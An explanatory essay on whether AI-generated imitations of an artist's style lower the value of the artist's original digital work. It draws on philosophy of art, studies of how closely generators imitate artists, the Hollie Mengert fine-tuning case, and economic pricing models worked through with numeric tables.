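# Whether generated images in an artist's style lower the value of the artist's original digital work

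## What an original digital picture is and what it can be worth

An image generator is a computer program that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Many generators will imitate a particular artist's style if the prompt includes the artist's name, and a user can train a generator further on one artist's pictures to make the resemblance closer. A generator used in either way is a style-imitating model, and an imitation is an image it generates in an artist's style that is not a copy of any one work. Imitations cost almost nothing to make, and many illustrators, comic artists and makers of art for screens fear that a supply of these images lowers the value of their own work.

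The fear that generated images devalue the work they imitate reached a wide public in March 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an image feature that could redraw pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, quote Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, who objected that this "treats Ghibli so cheaply". "Cheaply" could mean for too little money or with too little respect, and a studio can suffer either one alone. The word "original" is also unclear when the picture is a computer file.

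### One work, any number of copies

The original of Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks* is one canvas in one museum. D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*, imagine a student who paints a duplicate of it. However close the likeness, her canvas is not a Hopper, and offering it as one would make her a forger. If she copies out Ezra Pound's two-line poem "In a Station of the Metro", her sheet of paper is not Pound's manuscript, but the poem on it is as genuinely Pound's as in any printed book. She cannot forge the poem by copying it, though she can plagiarise it by putting her own name to it. She could go to jail for damaging the Hopper, but if she damages her copy of the poem, she can write another.

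The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), called painting autographic, meaning that even the most exact duplicate is not genuine, and poetry allographic, meaning that any correctly spelled copy is the poem. An autographic work can still have many genuine examples. Rodin's *The Thinker* exists in many castings and Dürer's woodcut *Four Horsemen* in many impressions, but a matching bronze or print made by other means is only a copy or a forgery. A genuine impression of the woodcut, for instance, has to come from Dürer's own block.

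A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 that set its red, green and blue. Anyone who copies the numbers has the picture itself, not a likeness of it, even if the new file uses a different format. The Computer Arts Society credits Herbert Franke, an early practitioner of computer art, with recognizing in 1971 that if anyone can copy a work exactly, the original loses its primacy in the art world. According to the society, the nearest thing to an original was the code that generated the picture.

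John Zeimbekis objected that people look at screens, not numbers, and that neighbouring shades can look the same. A viewer can tell blue at level 127 from blue at level 131, but can tell neither from blue at level 130, so nobody could tell by eye which numbers a screen is showing. Zeimbekis allowed that digital pictures can still have identical copies, because screens keep the differences too small to notice. By that standard, though, a careful enough engineer could also make an identical *Nighthawks*, and Goodman's distinction would fail. D'Cruz and Magnus reply that the levels differ physically whether or not an eye can detect it, and that two displays of one picture may look plainly different, as when the same black-and-white image appeared green on one 1980s monitor and amber on another. Their reply seems right, and it fits how people behave, since nobody regards the picture on a phone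 as a forgery of the picture on a laptop.

If no single file is the original, the original must be something else. D'Cruz and Magnus borrow an answer from the philosopher Joseph Moore, who wrote about music. The word "work" can mean either a structure (these notes, these pixels) or a thing with a particular origin (what this person made on this occasion). Suppose somebody in Canada doodles grey splodges in a drawing program, and a computer in China, running at random, happens to produce a file that matches pixel for pixel. The two are the same image in structure, but they are different works in origin, since the top-left pixel is grey in one because a person chose grey and in the other because of how a program ran. For most pictures, structure and origin go together, so nobody needs to choose between them.

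An original digital picture is one the artist made, and every authorised copy of it is that same original. Its author and history make it original. An imitation shares neither, because its pixels are new and the artist did not place them. It is a different picture that resembles the artist's body of work, so it is not a copy, and it is a forgery only if somebody passes it off under the artist's name. Any harm it does to the value of the artist's work must therefore happen differently from ordinary piracy, in which people take the artist's own picture without paying.

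An artist can limit copies of a digital work even though it is easy to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Digital Art* describes Craig Kalpakjian's *Corridor* (1995), a computer animation that leads the viewer slowly down an empty office hallway. The San Francisco Museum of Modern Art holds the work and controls access to the imagery, which could circulate widely but does not, as the artist intended. Net art, which artists make for the web, instead has a new instance each time somebody opens the page. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the artist's instructions determine whether a digital work is singular or "multiple with no original display". Scarcity in digital art therefore depends on the artist, or whoever controls the work, committing to limit copies and keeping that commitment.

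### What digital artists sell

Because copying a digital picture costs nothing, much of what digital artists sell is something other than the file itself, and imitations may affect each product differently.

Commissions are pictures made to order, and illustrators mostly charge for them by the job. In the magazine Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), 174 of the 342 illustrators who said how they price their work named a project fee, and only 41 named a day rate. Commissions are the product that an imitation can most directly replace, because the buyer wants a new picture that fits a description and a generator supplies one.

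A licence is permission to use a picture for a stated purpose, such as a book cover or an advertising campaign. The licence fee usually comes on top of the fee for making the picture, and it rises with the extent of the use. One illustrator told Creative Boom that handing over the full copyright "basically triples the final fee". An artist who earns part of her income from licences could lose some of it if a client finds that an imitation serves the same purpose and needs no permission from her.

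Prints and other goods bring in money from people who already like the artist. The illustrators' site Hireillo surveyed 1,500 illustrators worldwide. The survey's author, Darren Di Lieto, lists private commissions, editorial work, and prints sold online and at conventions among the things that still work for many of them, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025).

Kim and colleagues describe how artists use free pictures to earn money on Pixiv, the largest platform for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics, with more than 100 million registered users. Artists post illustrations that anyone can view for free, then sell some of their audience monthly subscriptions to further work, either through Pixiv's own service, Fanbox, or elsewhere, such as on Patreon. They also take paid requests and sell printed books. A free picture therefore helps the artist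 earn a living as long as people see it. An imitation that nobody pays for can reduce this income by taking up viewers' time.

Collectors buy limited editions relying on the artist's promise to issue only a set number of instances. The art fair company Art Basel (2026) reports that 51% of the 3,100 wealthy collectors in its survey with the bank UBS bought a digital artwork in 2025. At its 2026 fair in Basel, works from Jan Robert Leegte's *Orbits* series cost between $2,500 and $6,000, and an edition of John Gerrard's simulation *STANDARD* went to a private collection for $500,000. Art Basel profits from a lively market, and its figures describe wealthy buyers. Still, the figures show that some people will pay a great deal for works that a machine could copy perfectly.

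Blockchain tokens, or NFTs, are meant to give such buyers something to own. A token is an entry in a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it records who holds the title the token represents. It does not stop anyone from copying the picture. In March 2021 the auction house Christie's sold a tokenised work by the digital artist Beeple, *Everydays: The First 5000 Days*, for $69.3 million. Several marketplaces from those years have since shut, including Nifty Gateway in February 2026. *Nifty Gateway has shut down, but NFTs are not dead* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the artist duo LoVid now sell tokenised works through galleries or from their studio, and attach tokens to paintings, photographs and video as certificates of authenticity. These tokens are evidence of who made the work, which an imitation of the duo's style cannot share.

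### Five things "worth" can mean

In *Artificial Authenticity*, the legal scholar Adler (2023) asks why buyers in these markets pay vast sums for something that other people can seemingly have for free. Distinguishing the senses of "worth" resolves part of this puzzle.

Price is what a buyer pays for one picture, or for one use of it. An artist's yearly income also depends on how many buyers the artist has. If an illustrator kept her rate but lost half her clients, a study of prices alone would miss her loss. Among the 90 British illustrators who gave Creative Boom a usable figure, the typical day rate was £350, but that has to cover unpaid days between jobs, projects that overrun, and tax. "My salary is not 365 x my day rate," one respondent wrote. Income trends also differ among illustrators. In the Hireillo survey, median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States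 and Britain and shrinking for those who worked part time.

A picture's usefulness to the buyer is what it does for them, such as selling a book, filling a page or making a game look finished. Good negotiators base their prices on this usefulness. An illustrator with more than twenty years' experience told Creative Boom that art for an independent band's T-shirt should not cost the same as art that drives revenue for Apple, even though the drawing might take just as long. Many of these uses do not depend on who made the picture.

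Resale value is what a later buyer would pay a collector for a picture. It depends on what other collectors will want, so reputation and scarcity affect it more than the picture's appearance does. A client who commissions a magazine illustration has no resale value to lose, but for the owner of a numbered edition, resale value may matter more than anything else. It can fall even if the owner likes the picture as much as ever.

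Artistic worth is how good or important the picture is as art, whatever anyone pays. In *Unlimited Editions*, Leitch and Chen (2025) base an argument about imitation on it. They use Kate Compton's term "Bach faucet" for a system that produces endless work in a style people once prized, and argue that the endless supply makes the output worthless. An artist's own body of work is finite because every artist dies, and in their view that limit is the basis of its value. The argument is strongest for collectors, since the number of Renoirs is limited and a perfect new imitation would not count as one. It is much weaker for an illustrator whose client needs one cover by Friday, because that client doesn't benefit from the artist's work being finite. "Worthless" is also ambiguous here, since something in endless supply can have a price near zero and still be useful. Working illustrators are afraid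 of useful pictures that cost nothing.

### Value in itself and value beside an alternative

One further distinction applies to all of these, and an example from outside art shows it. A woman leaving work late could take a taxi home, and she would pay at most £20 for the ride. That maximum is her willingness to pay. Then the city starts a night bus. It is slower and stops some way from her door, so she would pay at most £14 for it, but the fare is only £2, which leaves her £12 better off than if she had no way home. She will now pay no more than £8 for the taxi, because at any higher fare the bus is the better bargain.

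The taxi's absolute value, meaning what the ride is worth to her regardless of the alternatives, is still £20. Its comparative value, which is the absolute value minus the net benefit of the best alternative, has dropped to £8. That is the most a buyer who wants only one ride will pay once the alternative exists. The ride itself has not changed, but £8 is too little for a driver who needs £12 a trip. A passenger who would not take the bus at any fare has no relevant alternative, so for her the taxi's comparative value stays at £20.

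Now suppose the new buses clog the road, so the taxi takes half an hour. The woman would pay only £15 for such a slow ride, even if she could not take the bus. This time the ride's absolute value has fallen, because the buses have made the ride itself worse.

Imitations could affect an original's value in two ways. They could offer a cheaper substitute without changing people's regard for the original, or they could change how the original itself strikes people, for instance by making its look seem commonplace. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. A drop in sales after image generators arrive may mean only that buyers have switched to the cheaper substitute. To show the second effect, a fall in absolute value, a researcher has to find that people think less of the original when no imitation is on offer in its place.

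### Style, and the question in full

An imitation copies an artist's style rather than a particular work. A style is the set of recurring features by which viewers recognise many pictures as one artist's, such as the weight of the line, the favoured colours, the way of drawing a face and the habits of composition. Pictures the artist never made can also have these features, so a generator can add new pictures in that style.

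Leitch and Chen want "style" to also mean the outcome of a struggle, in which an artist works through influences and technical limits towards a way of seeing. The Impressionists painted as they did partly because the metal paint tube, which John Rand invented in 1841, let them carry bright colours outdoors, and partly because photographs had shown them cropped scenes and odd angles. A generator can reproduce their loose brushwork without any of this history. Leitch and Chen are right that the history matters to many people who care about art, but it is better treated as part of authorship. "Style" is clearer as the name for the visible features alone, since those are what a generator can imitate. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, not a style as such.

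Any answer to whether imitations lower the value of an artist's work has to specify the work, the person it has value to, and the comparison being made. The work could be an existing picture, the next commission or a numbered edition. It could have value to the artist, a client with a deadline, a subscriber, a collector or a viewer who pays nothing. The comparison could be with the same original in a world without image generators, or with the imitation a buyer could have today. The worry is that people who can get an imitation for almost nothing will give the artist less money or attention for an original than they otherwise would have, and perhaps also that the original will mean less to people who never considered buying the imitation.

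## How a model imitates one artist and how close it comes

An image generator learns styles from pictures that its developers gather from the web along with the text beside them. One such collection, LAION, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion webpages. During training, the program turns each picture into a compact list of numbers that records its features, predicts that list from the caption, and adjusts its internal settings, or weights, to reduce the error. After training, it needs only a prompt, from which it predicts a list of features and decodes that list into pixels. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper about software that alters artists' pictures so that models trained on them learn the wrong style, describes two ways to make a generator imitate one artist.

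### Naming the artist in a prompt

The easier way, which leaves the model unchanged, is to write the artist's name into the prompt, as in "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski". Many pictures by Rutkowski, a Polish artist, were in the training data with his name in their captions, so training linked the name to the features those pictures share. This can fail for artists with few captioned pictures online, a group that probably includes most working illustrators.

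In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 prompts by users of the image generator Midjourney and found that 14.7% named one artist and a further 10.8% named several. For 110 artists whom users often name, they also used software to score how closely generated pictures resembled the average of the artist's real ones, with 1 as the maximum. With SDXL, a general model that anyone can download, the score averaged 0.570 for short prompts and 0.476 for long ones. The other words in a long prompt reduce the name's effect, and the style also tends to weaken when the user asks for a subject unlike anything in the artist's work.

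Newer models do not always respond better to artists' names. When Su and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, adding an artist's name often changed the style little or not at all, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training pictures. Some companies also refuse requests to imitate an artist. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* quotes a rule from OpenAI's 2025 documentation under which ChatGPT declines to imitate living artists. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that the company still permitted the style of a whole studio. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, contains no rule on artists' styles, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still refuses.

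Images are cheap to generate. OpenAI's *Image generation API* lists its 2025 model, gpt-image-1, at roughly $0.02 for a low-quality square image and $0.19 for a high-quality one.

### Training a model further on the artist's pictures

Further training, called fine-tuning, can teach a model to imitate artists whose names have no effect in a prompt. The user collects a few dozen of the artist's pictures and writes a caption for each, including a made-up word that will stand for the style. *Training FLUX.2 LoRAs*, a guide from fal, a company that rents out image models, gives an example caption that describes a blue car on a street and ends "in d1g1t4l digital oil painting style". Because the caption already describes the car and the street, the model learns to link the made-up word to the look that all the pictures share.

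Training then resumes where the developers stopped, using only these pictures. Many users now leave the general model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on file, called a LoRA. Either way, a few dozen pictures are enough because the general model can already draw cars, forests and princesses, and the new training only has to add the artist's style. Given the made-up word and any subject, the resulting style-imitating model generates that subject in something like the artist's style, even if the artist never drew it.

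Shan and colleagues reported in 2023 that 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card were enough to train a model to imitate an artist. fal's *FLUX 2 Trainer* now charges $6.40 for 1,000 steps of training on FLUX.2, a much newer model, and fal charges $0.021 per megapixel to generate pictures with the trained model. Somebody could therefore train a model and generate a thousand one-megapixel imitations for under $30, a small fraction of an illustrator's usual day rate.

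Some current models let a user upload a few of the artist's pictures with the prompt and ask for another in the same style, without training the model further. Nano Banana 2, one of Google's image models, accepts up to 14 pictures in a prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*.

### Hollie Mengert's 32 illustrations

Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned by email in autumn 2022 that somebody had trained a model on her work. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed both her and the man who trained it.

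Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian student of mechanical engineering in Canada, wanted to make comic books that would have taken him years to draw. General models did not produce a consistent comic-book style. Kalu had never come across Hollie Mengert's work until he tried to help another Reddit user whose attempt to train a model on it had gone badly. He improved the set of pictures, settled on 32, and trained the general model Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth, a technique Google had announced in August 2022. Training took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. He then released the model under an open licence, and anyone could use it by typing "holliemengert artstyle" into a prompt.

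Mengert told Baio that it felt invasive and that she would have refused if anyone had asked her. She could not have consented to the use of some of the pictures, because she drew them for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, who own them. She was most troubled that her name was on the tool. She was also not impressed by the likeness. In the most popular comment on Reddit, a user supposed that thousands of people could now copy her style "almost exactly". Mengert recognised her brush textures and some of her colours and shapes, which she called the "most surface-level area of art". She did not find the authentic expressions and relatable characters she prides herself on, and said of the characters, "I didn't see myself in it."

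Kalu thought the training was legal and the technology inevitable, though he conceded that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". After hearing that Mengert was unhappy, he renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note saying that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

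### Three degrees of closeness

Mengert and the commenter could both be right, because they were applying different standards. A generated picture may have only an artist's general look, meaning the line, palette and finish that a casual viewer would recognise. A harder test is whether people who know the artist's work well, or the artist herself, would accept the picture as a new piece of hers. Some generated pictures are near-duplicates of a particular existing work.

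A near-duplicate repeats choices the artist has already made and adds none, so it is a copy, not just a very good imitation, and it competes with the existing picture much as a pirated file does. A generated picture that she could have made but hasn't competes instead with the next picture she makes.

Near-duplicates can arise when a model has memorised a training picture. A phrase such as "a castle at dusk" normally accompanies many different pictures, and the model learns what they have in common. But if one picture appears many times with the same caption, or if a user trains for too long on very few pictures, the model can reduce its error most easily by reproducing the picture it was trained on. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), ordinary generation from a memorised prompt moves towards the training image associated with it, largely because of particular "trigger"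 words in the prompt. Developers can steer generation away from the memorised prompt, but steering too strongly makes the picture lose its structure. Kalu told Baio that Stable Diffusion does not store the originals, since training had reduced more than 100 terabytes of images to a 4-gigabyte file. That is a good argument about the typical training picture, but it does not rule out that a model has retained a few.

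### What the measurements show

In 2023 the Glaze team (Shan and colleagues) ran the best-known early survey. They showed 1,207 people, nearly all professional or part-time artists, original work by 23 artists beside generated imitations of their styles. Of the respondents, 77% called the imitation successful or very successful, 19% somewhat successful, and fewer than 5% unsuccessful. Several said they could spot differences on close inspection but doubted that the public would notice. The team recruited respondents through professional networks that were already organising against image generators, and the respondents judged other people's styles from a few examples. The survey is good evidence that models of that time could capture an artist's general look, but weaker evidence that the images could pass as the artist's own work.

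In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve contemporary artists from five European countries to grade ChatGPT's imitations of their work. Each artist lent three works, and the 36 originals included paintings, drawings, sculptures and installations. The researchers uploaded each work to ChatGPT and asked for two new pieces in the artist's spirit, technique and style but with a different composition and concept, which made 72 imitations. On a scale of 1 to 10, the artists gave the imitations an average of 3.58 for how far they recognised their own artistic language and 4.83 for aesthetic or artistic value.

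The same researchers also used five computer vision models to measure how far each imitation was from its original. The imitations were very close in colour and texture but much further away in composition and fine detail, which the researchers call a "compositional gap". This finding deserves less weight than the artists' grades. The prompt had asked for a different composition, so a model that followed it would score badly on this measure. The researchers also did not report how far apart two works by the same artist usually are, so it is unclear whether the imitations fell outside the artist's normal range.

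A few months later, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back to Back with a Copy*, using the same artists, works and prompt but a newer image model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro version of Nano Banana. Recognition rose to 4.99, while the grade for artistic value fell to 4.26. The artist Philip Patkowitsch said that Gemini's versions "actually present my works better", but only because they reused parts of his pictures. Some of the gain in likeness may therefore come from copying. A model can thus produce near-duplicates of uploaded pictures without having memorised them. In the earlier test, ChatGPT had put a version of another participant's painting into a picture meant to be in Patkowitsch's style.

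The fall from 77% approval in 2023 to grades below 5 in 2026 does not show that the models got worse. The 2023 judges were mostly judging other people's styles, while the 2026 judges were judging their own, which they know better and may be reluctant to see reproduced. The later studies also used one uploaded picture at a time instead of further training, and their artists came mostly from a single gallery and made conceptual work, which is harder to imitate than a character illustration. Some of these artists' complaints were about physical surface, which does less to distinguish the work of an illustrator who draws on a screen. Tom Chamberlain, who builds up his drawings by erasing and redrawing marks, said the imitations made him want "more hand, more touch".

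Software can score far more pictures than artists can, but the scores are easy to misread. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, asked four recent generators for pictures in the styles of eight dead artists, naming the artist in each prompt. He used a common style score to compare each result with the real works of 89 artists. For Goya, Hals, Grimshaw and Sharaku, 88 of 95 pictures ranked closest to the right artist. For Levitan, Zurbarán, Doré and Kyōsai, only 1 of 92 did. But only 2 of 24 real works by those last four ranked closest to their own maker, so the low figure doesn't prove that the generators failed. Levitan's works, for example, scored closer to those of Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter. High scores can mislead too. When Frochte removed Goya's name from the prompts and asked only for the technique and subject, all 18 pictures still ranked as Goyas,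 because the score was mostly detecting etchings.

In a separate test on an older model, FLUX.1, Frochte found that further training helped the model imitate an artist when using the artist's name alone did not. The share of pictures in Monet's style that ranked closest to Monet rose from 0% to 27% after the training.

### Where imitations still fall short in 2026

General picture quality has improved greatly. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at 5.25 out of 10 and its successor, GPT Image 2, at 9.10. Likeness to a particular artist has improved much less in the tests so far, although those tests did not include the newest models. None of these researchers asked a living illustrator to grade pictures from a 2026 model trained on her work, which is the test that matters most to someone in Mengert's position.

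The gap between models and artists is probably closing fastest in consistency across a series of pictures. A comic or a children's book needs characters that look the same on every page, which Kalu could not get from general models in 2022. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT Images 2.5 retains more of a picture's details when a user changes the setting or style, and a user can give Nano Banana 2 several pictures of one character. But the artists in the two pastiche studies graded individual pictures, so their grades don't show whether a model can keep an artist's characters consistent for forty pages.

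Content is harder to imitate. According to Dinu and colleagues, Gemini often failed to follow the instructions and produced images closer to famous works such as Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, and both Gemini and ChatGPT tended to finish pictures that the artists had deliberately left unfinished. Ion Grigorescu made a similar complaint about ChatGPT's version of his painting *Măriuca*, which he had not meant to be visually complete. He thought only the bed cover was in the right spirit.

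The models did worst at reproducing the artist's intention. Ciprian Mureșan's *Pioneers* shows communist youth as rebels and villains to mock the Romanian propaganda of the 1980s. Gemini and ChatGPT each produced ordinary patriotic drummers, and the two sets looked strikingly alike. The essay *Style-Aware Generative Models* gives a reason to expect this. Like Leitch and Chen, it ties a style to the history behind it, and it argues that generators treat a style as a collection of visual elements to recombine. The missing irony is the point of Mureșan's picture, but a buyer who only needs a picture of drummers, such as a magazine, would not miss it.

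## How a cheap substitute changes what buyers will pay

A magazine editor who doesn't need the irony in Mureșan's *Pioneers* might still prefer his picture to the drummers Gemini generated. Whether she pays for it depends on how much better she thinks it is and how little the drummers would cost her. Economists have a rule for choices like this that explains how a picture's price can collapse even when nobody's opinion of it changes.

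### The most a buyer will pay

Suppose a publisher needs one picture for a book cover. An illustrator's original would be worth £500 to the publisher. An imitation looks a little generic, so it would be worth only £350. It would cost about £20, mostly for the time a designer spends writing prompts and throwing away bad results, which would leave the publisher £330 better off. The publisher will therefore not pay the illustrator more than £170, because at a higher fee the original would leave it less than £330 better off.

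Let V be what the original is worth to the buyer, W what the imitation is worth, and c what the imitation costs. If W exceeds c, the most the buyer will pay for the original is V − (W − c). If W is less than c, the imitation isn't worth getting, and the buyer will pay up to V for the original. V is the original's absolute value, and V − (W − c) is its comparative value.

The publisher still thinks the original is worth £500, but an illustrator who needs £300 to cover her time will lose the job. If a better model raises W to £450, the most the publisher will pay her drops to £70.

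MIT OpenCourseWare's *Pricing Economic Value to the Customer*, a set of notes for a business course, derives the same rule from the seller's side. A seller can charge at most the rival's price plus the extra value of her own product, which for the illustrator is £20 plus £150. The notes warn sellers to identify their closest rival honestly. For example, a company that sells online video calls may compare itself with expensive conferencing lines when its real rival is Skype, which is free. Illustrators likewise tend to compare their fees with those of other illustrators, which for some clients is now the wrong comparison. The notes also advise sellers to charge less than the ceiling in most cases, because a buyer who pays the full ceiling gains nothing by choosing that seller. Actual fees may therefore fall further than the rule suggests.

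The rule applies to ordinary shopping too. *Correcting Flaws in Measuring Willingness to Pay* (He, Anderson and Rucker, 2023) gives the example of a shopper who would pay $18 for a Riesling when the alternative is a $15 Chardonnay, but perhaps not once the Chardonnay is on sale for $12. By the rule, her limit is now $15. The paper criticises surveys that ask people what they would pay for something without naming the alternative. The criticism also applies to research on art, since someone thinking of a free imitation will name a lower figure than someone thinking only of the original.

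W is the buyer's judgement, and the artist may disagree with it. *Copying style, Extracting value* (2024) examined what illustrators think of style-transfer software. The illustrators did not expect the software to get close to what they do, but the study concluded that a shallow copy "might be enough for their clients". The low grades that Dinu and colleagues' artists gave to imitations of their own work are therefore weak evidence about W.

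Buyers could hire human imitators long before image generators existed. One commenter on the forum post *Some Thoughts on AI Art* points out that people who can draw convincing Disney characters have always been easy to find. Their work may have been closer to the original than a generator's, but they charged for their time. The post itself notes that a good human imitator might not save a company any money. In the rule's terms, W and c were both high, and generators have brought c close to zero.

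### Buyers who want both

The rule assumes that the buyer has a use for only one picture. That is true of the publisher, who needs one cover, but less true of a fan who might hang the artist's print on her wall and also use an imitation as her phone background. If the two pictures serve entirely separate purposes, the fan will still pay V for the print.

Most cases probably fall in between. Suppose the print alone is worth £60 to the fan, a free imitation alone is worth £48, and the two together are worth £75. She can have the imitation anyway, so she will pay at most the £27 that the print adds. If she could use only one picture, she would pay at most £12 for the print.

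An imitation can also raise the price of an original. If playing with imitations made the fan like the artist so much more that the print and the imitations together were worth £120 to her, she would pay up to £72 for the print, more than before imitations existed. Economists call goods that raise each other's value complements.

### One hundred buyers

The rule gives the most that one buyer will pay. An artist who sells copies of a picture has to choose one price for many buyers, and a small example shows how imitations change that choice.

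There are 100 possible buyers, and each wants one picture. Their taste for this artist's work, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The original is worth £100t to a buyer, so the keenest would pay up to £100 and the least keen would pay nothing. An imitation is free and worth £100kt, where k measures how close buyers think it comes to the original. Extra copies cost the artist nothing, and she charges everyone the same price.

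*Pricing Information Goods in the Presence of Copying* (Belleflamme, 2002) studies a market with a cheap substitute, and *Digital Piracy* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2010) reviews the research that followed. In these models the substitute is an unauthorised copy. An imitation is a different picture, but the same reasoning about prices applies, because it requires only an alternative that is cheaper and somewhat less valued.

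Without imitations, a price of £p attracts 100 − p buyers, and the artist earns the most by charging £50, which sells 50 copies and brings in £2,500. Buyers value a copy at £75 on average, so they gain an average of £25 each, or £1,250 in total. The other 50 people go without. Together, the artist and buyers gain £3,750.

Now suppose free imitations arrive with k = 0.8. A buyer who valued the original at £100t can get £80t of value for free, so she will pay at most £20t for the original. The most any buyer will pay falls from £100 to £20, and the artist's best price is now £10. The same 50 people buy, but the artist earns only £500. Those 50 gain £65 each on average, and the others use imitations worth £20 to them on average. The total benefit rises to £4,750.

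| Closeness of the free imitation | Best price | Artist's income | Buyers' benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | £50 | £2,500 | £1,250 | £3,750 |
| k = 0.5 | £25 | £1,250 | £3,125 | £4,375 |
| k = 0.8 | £10 | £500 | £4,250 | £4,750 |
| k = 1 | £0 | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

In the example, the artist loses four-fifths of her income even though the original is as good as before and the same people buy it. Her income depends on the gap between the original and the imitation, and that gap has shrunk. The example contradicts the claim, sometimes made by people who defend image generators, that nothing is lost because the original is as good as before.

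At k = 0.8, the originals still sell and give their 50 owners £3,750 of benefit, the same as before the generators arrived. Artists sometimes say that cheap imitations make originals worthless, but in this case that is false in every sense of the word. At k = 1 the price does fall to zero, but the originals keep their absolute value, because every buyer would be willing to pay as much as before if the generators disappeared.

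The example also helps separate the harm done by imitating this artist's style from the harm done by image generators in general. Suppose generators could already make pictures in other styles worth £70t to the same buyers. The artist's income would be down to £750 before anybody imitated her, and imitation of her style would then cost her only another £250. Another commenter on *Some Thoughts on AI Art* believes this is the typical case. The commenter argues that styles are "imperfect but pretty good substitutes" for one another, so a generator trained on no copyrighted work would cause artists essentially the same problems. But if buyers specifically want this artist's look and value other generated pictures at only £20t, her income would be £2,000 without the imitations and £500 with them. The share of an artist's loss that comes from imitation of her style therefore depends on how strongly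 her buyers prefer that style.

### When the imitation costs something

Imitations are not entirely free, because making a good one takes time. Belleflamme and Peitz describe three ways a seller can respond to a cheap copy. She can ignore it if it is too poor or too expensive to tempt anyone, cut her price until nobody prefers the copy, or charge more than that and lose some buyers. With k held at 0.8, the example of the 100 buyers shows which response earns her the most as the cost of the imitation changes.

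| Cost of an imitation | Artist's best price | Originals sold | Artist's income | People using imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £50 | 50 | £2,500 | 0 |
| £20 | £25 | 75 | £1,875 | 0 |
| £10 | £15 | 75 | £1,125 | about 12 |
| £0 | £10 | 50 | £500 | 50 |

Suppose buyers can get an imitation for £20, and the artist halves her price to keep them. She has lost income even though nobody uses an imitation. Varian (2005) likewise argues in *Copying and Copyright* that the mere possibility of copying limits what a seller can charge, as a competitor would. Counting the imitations in circulation would therefore miss part of the harm to the artist.

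At current prices, imitating an artist's style with a generator takes more effort than money. This effort is central to the model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform that sells both creators' pictures and generated ones. In the model, buyers return to the creators if getting the right picture from a generator takes enough effort. If so, a generator that follows instructions better can hurt an artist as much as one that draws better.

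### How being different protects a price

If two products are identical, buyers choose the cheaper one, and competition drives the price down to the cost of production. Sellers can avoid this by offering different products. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) analyses markets in which products differ in quality, where the firm with the better product can charge more without driving its rival out. In the example of the 100 buyers, the artist's whole income comes from such a difference.

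Buyers may value an original above an imitation even when the two look the same. Suppose every buyer would pay an authenticity premium of £20 because the artist made the work herself, so that the original is worth £100t + £20. Without imitations, her best price is £60, and she earns £3,600 from 60 buyers. With perfect imitations (k = 1), the premium is her only advantage. She charges £20, all 100 people buy, and she earns £2,000, or 44% less. Her income is already down to £2,000 when k is 0.8, and further improvement in the imitations does not reduce it further. Her income with perfect imitations does depend on how many buyers care who made the picture, and would be £1,000 if only half of them would pay the premium.

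Pictures can also differ in how well they suit a particular buyer. A portrait of a spaniel is worth more to people who own spaniels. Luo and colleagues assume that a buyer who makes the effort can generate a picture that matches her taste exactly, but has to take creators' existing pictures as they are. She may therefore value the imitation more than the original, in which case an artist who sells only finished pictures may be unable to sell her one at any price.

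Artists of middling skill may be in the worst position. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a market in which generators work almost for free but cannot exceed a certain quality. Creators below that quality leave the market or switch to generators, while those far above it can still charge for the difference. Creators just above it disappear from the market because buyers will not pay enough for slightly better work to cover the much higher cost of making it by hand. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but the quality limit is rising and nobody knows where it will be in a few years. Zhang and Zhang's simulation of 50 human creators is not evidence that human artists will survive, because they chose its settings so that some would.

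### Copies, commissions and single sales

So far the artist has sold copies that cost her nothing to make. She keeps selling at any price above zero, so her loss comes from lower prices.

A commission takes time, so an illustrator can accept only a limited number and has a fee below which the work isn't worth doing. Suppose she can accept five commissions and the same 100 people want one. Without imitations, she can charge £95 and earn £475. With free imitations at k = 0.8, she can charge the five keenest buyers only £19 each. If she could earn £30 elsewhere in the time each commission takes, she will turn them all down. A survey of the fees charged by illustrators still taking commissions would therefore miss the £19 offers.

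An illustrator's limited time can also protect her, because she needs only a few loyal clients to fill it. Suppose 20 of the 100 people would never use an imitation, and their tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. She can fill her five places from this group at £75 each and earn £375, about a fifth less than before. The same 20 people help the artist who sells unlimited copies much less. Her best price is now about £12, and her income falls from £2,500 to about £595. Imitations may therefore barely affect an illustrator with a waiting list of devoted clients, even if they ruin a colleague who sells prints to a broad public.

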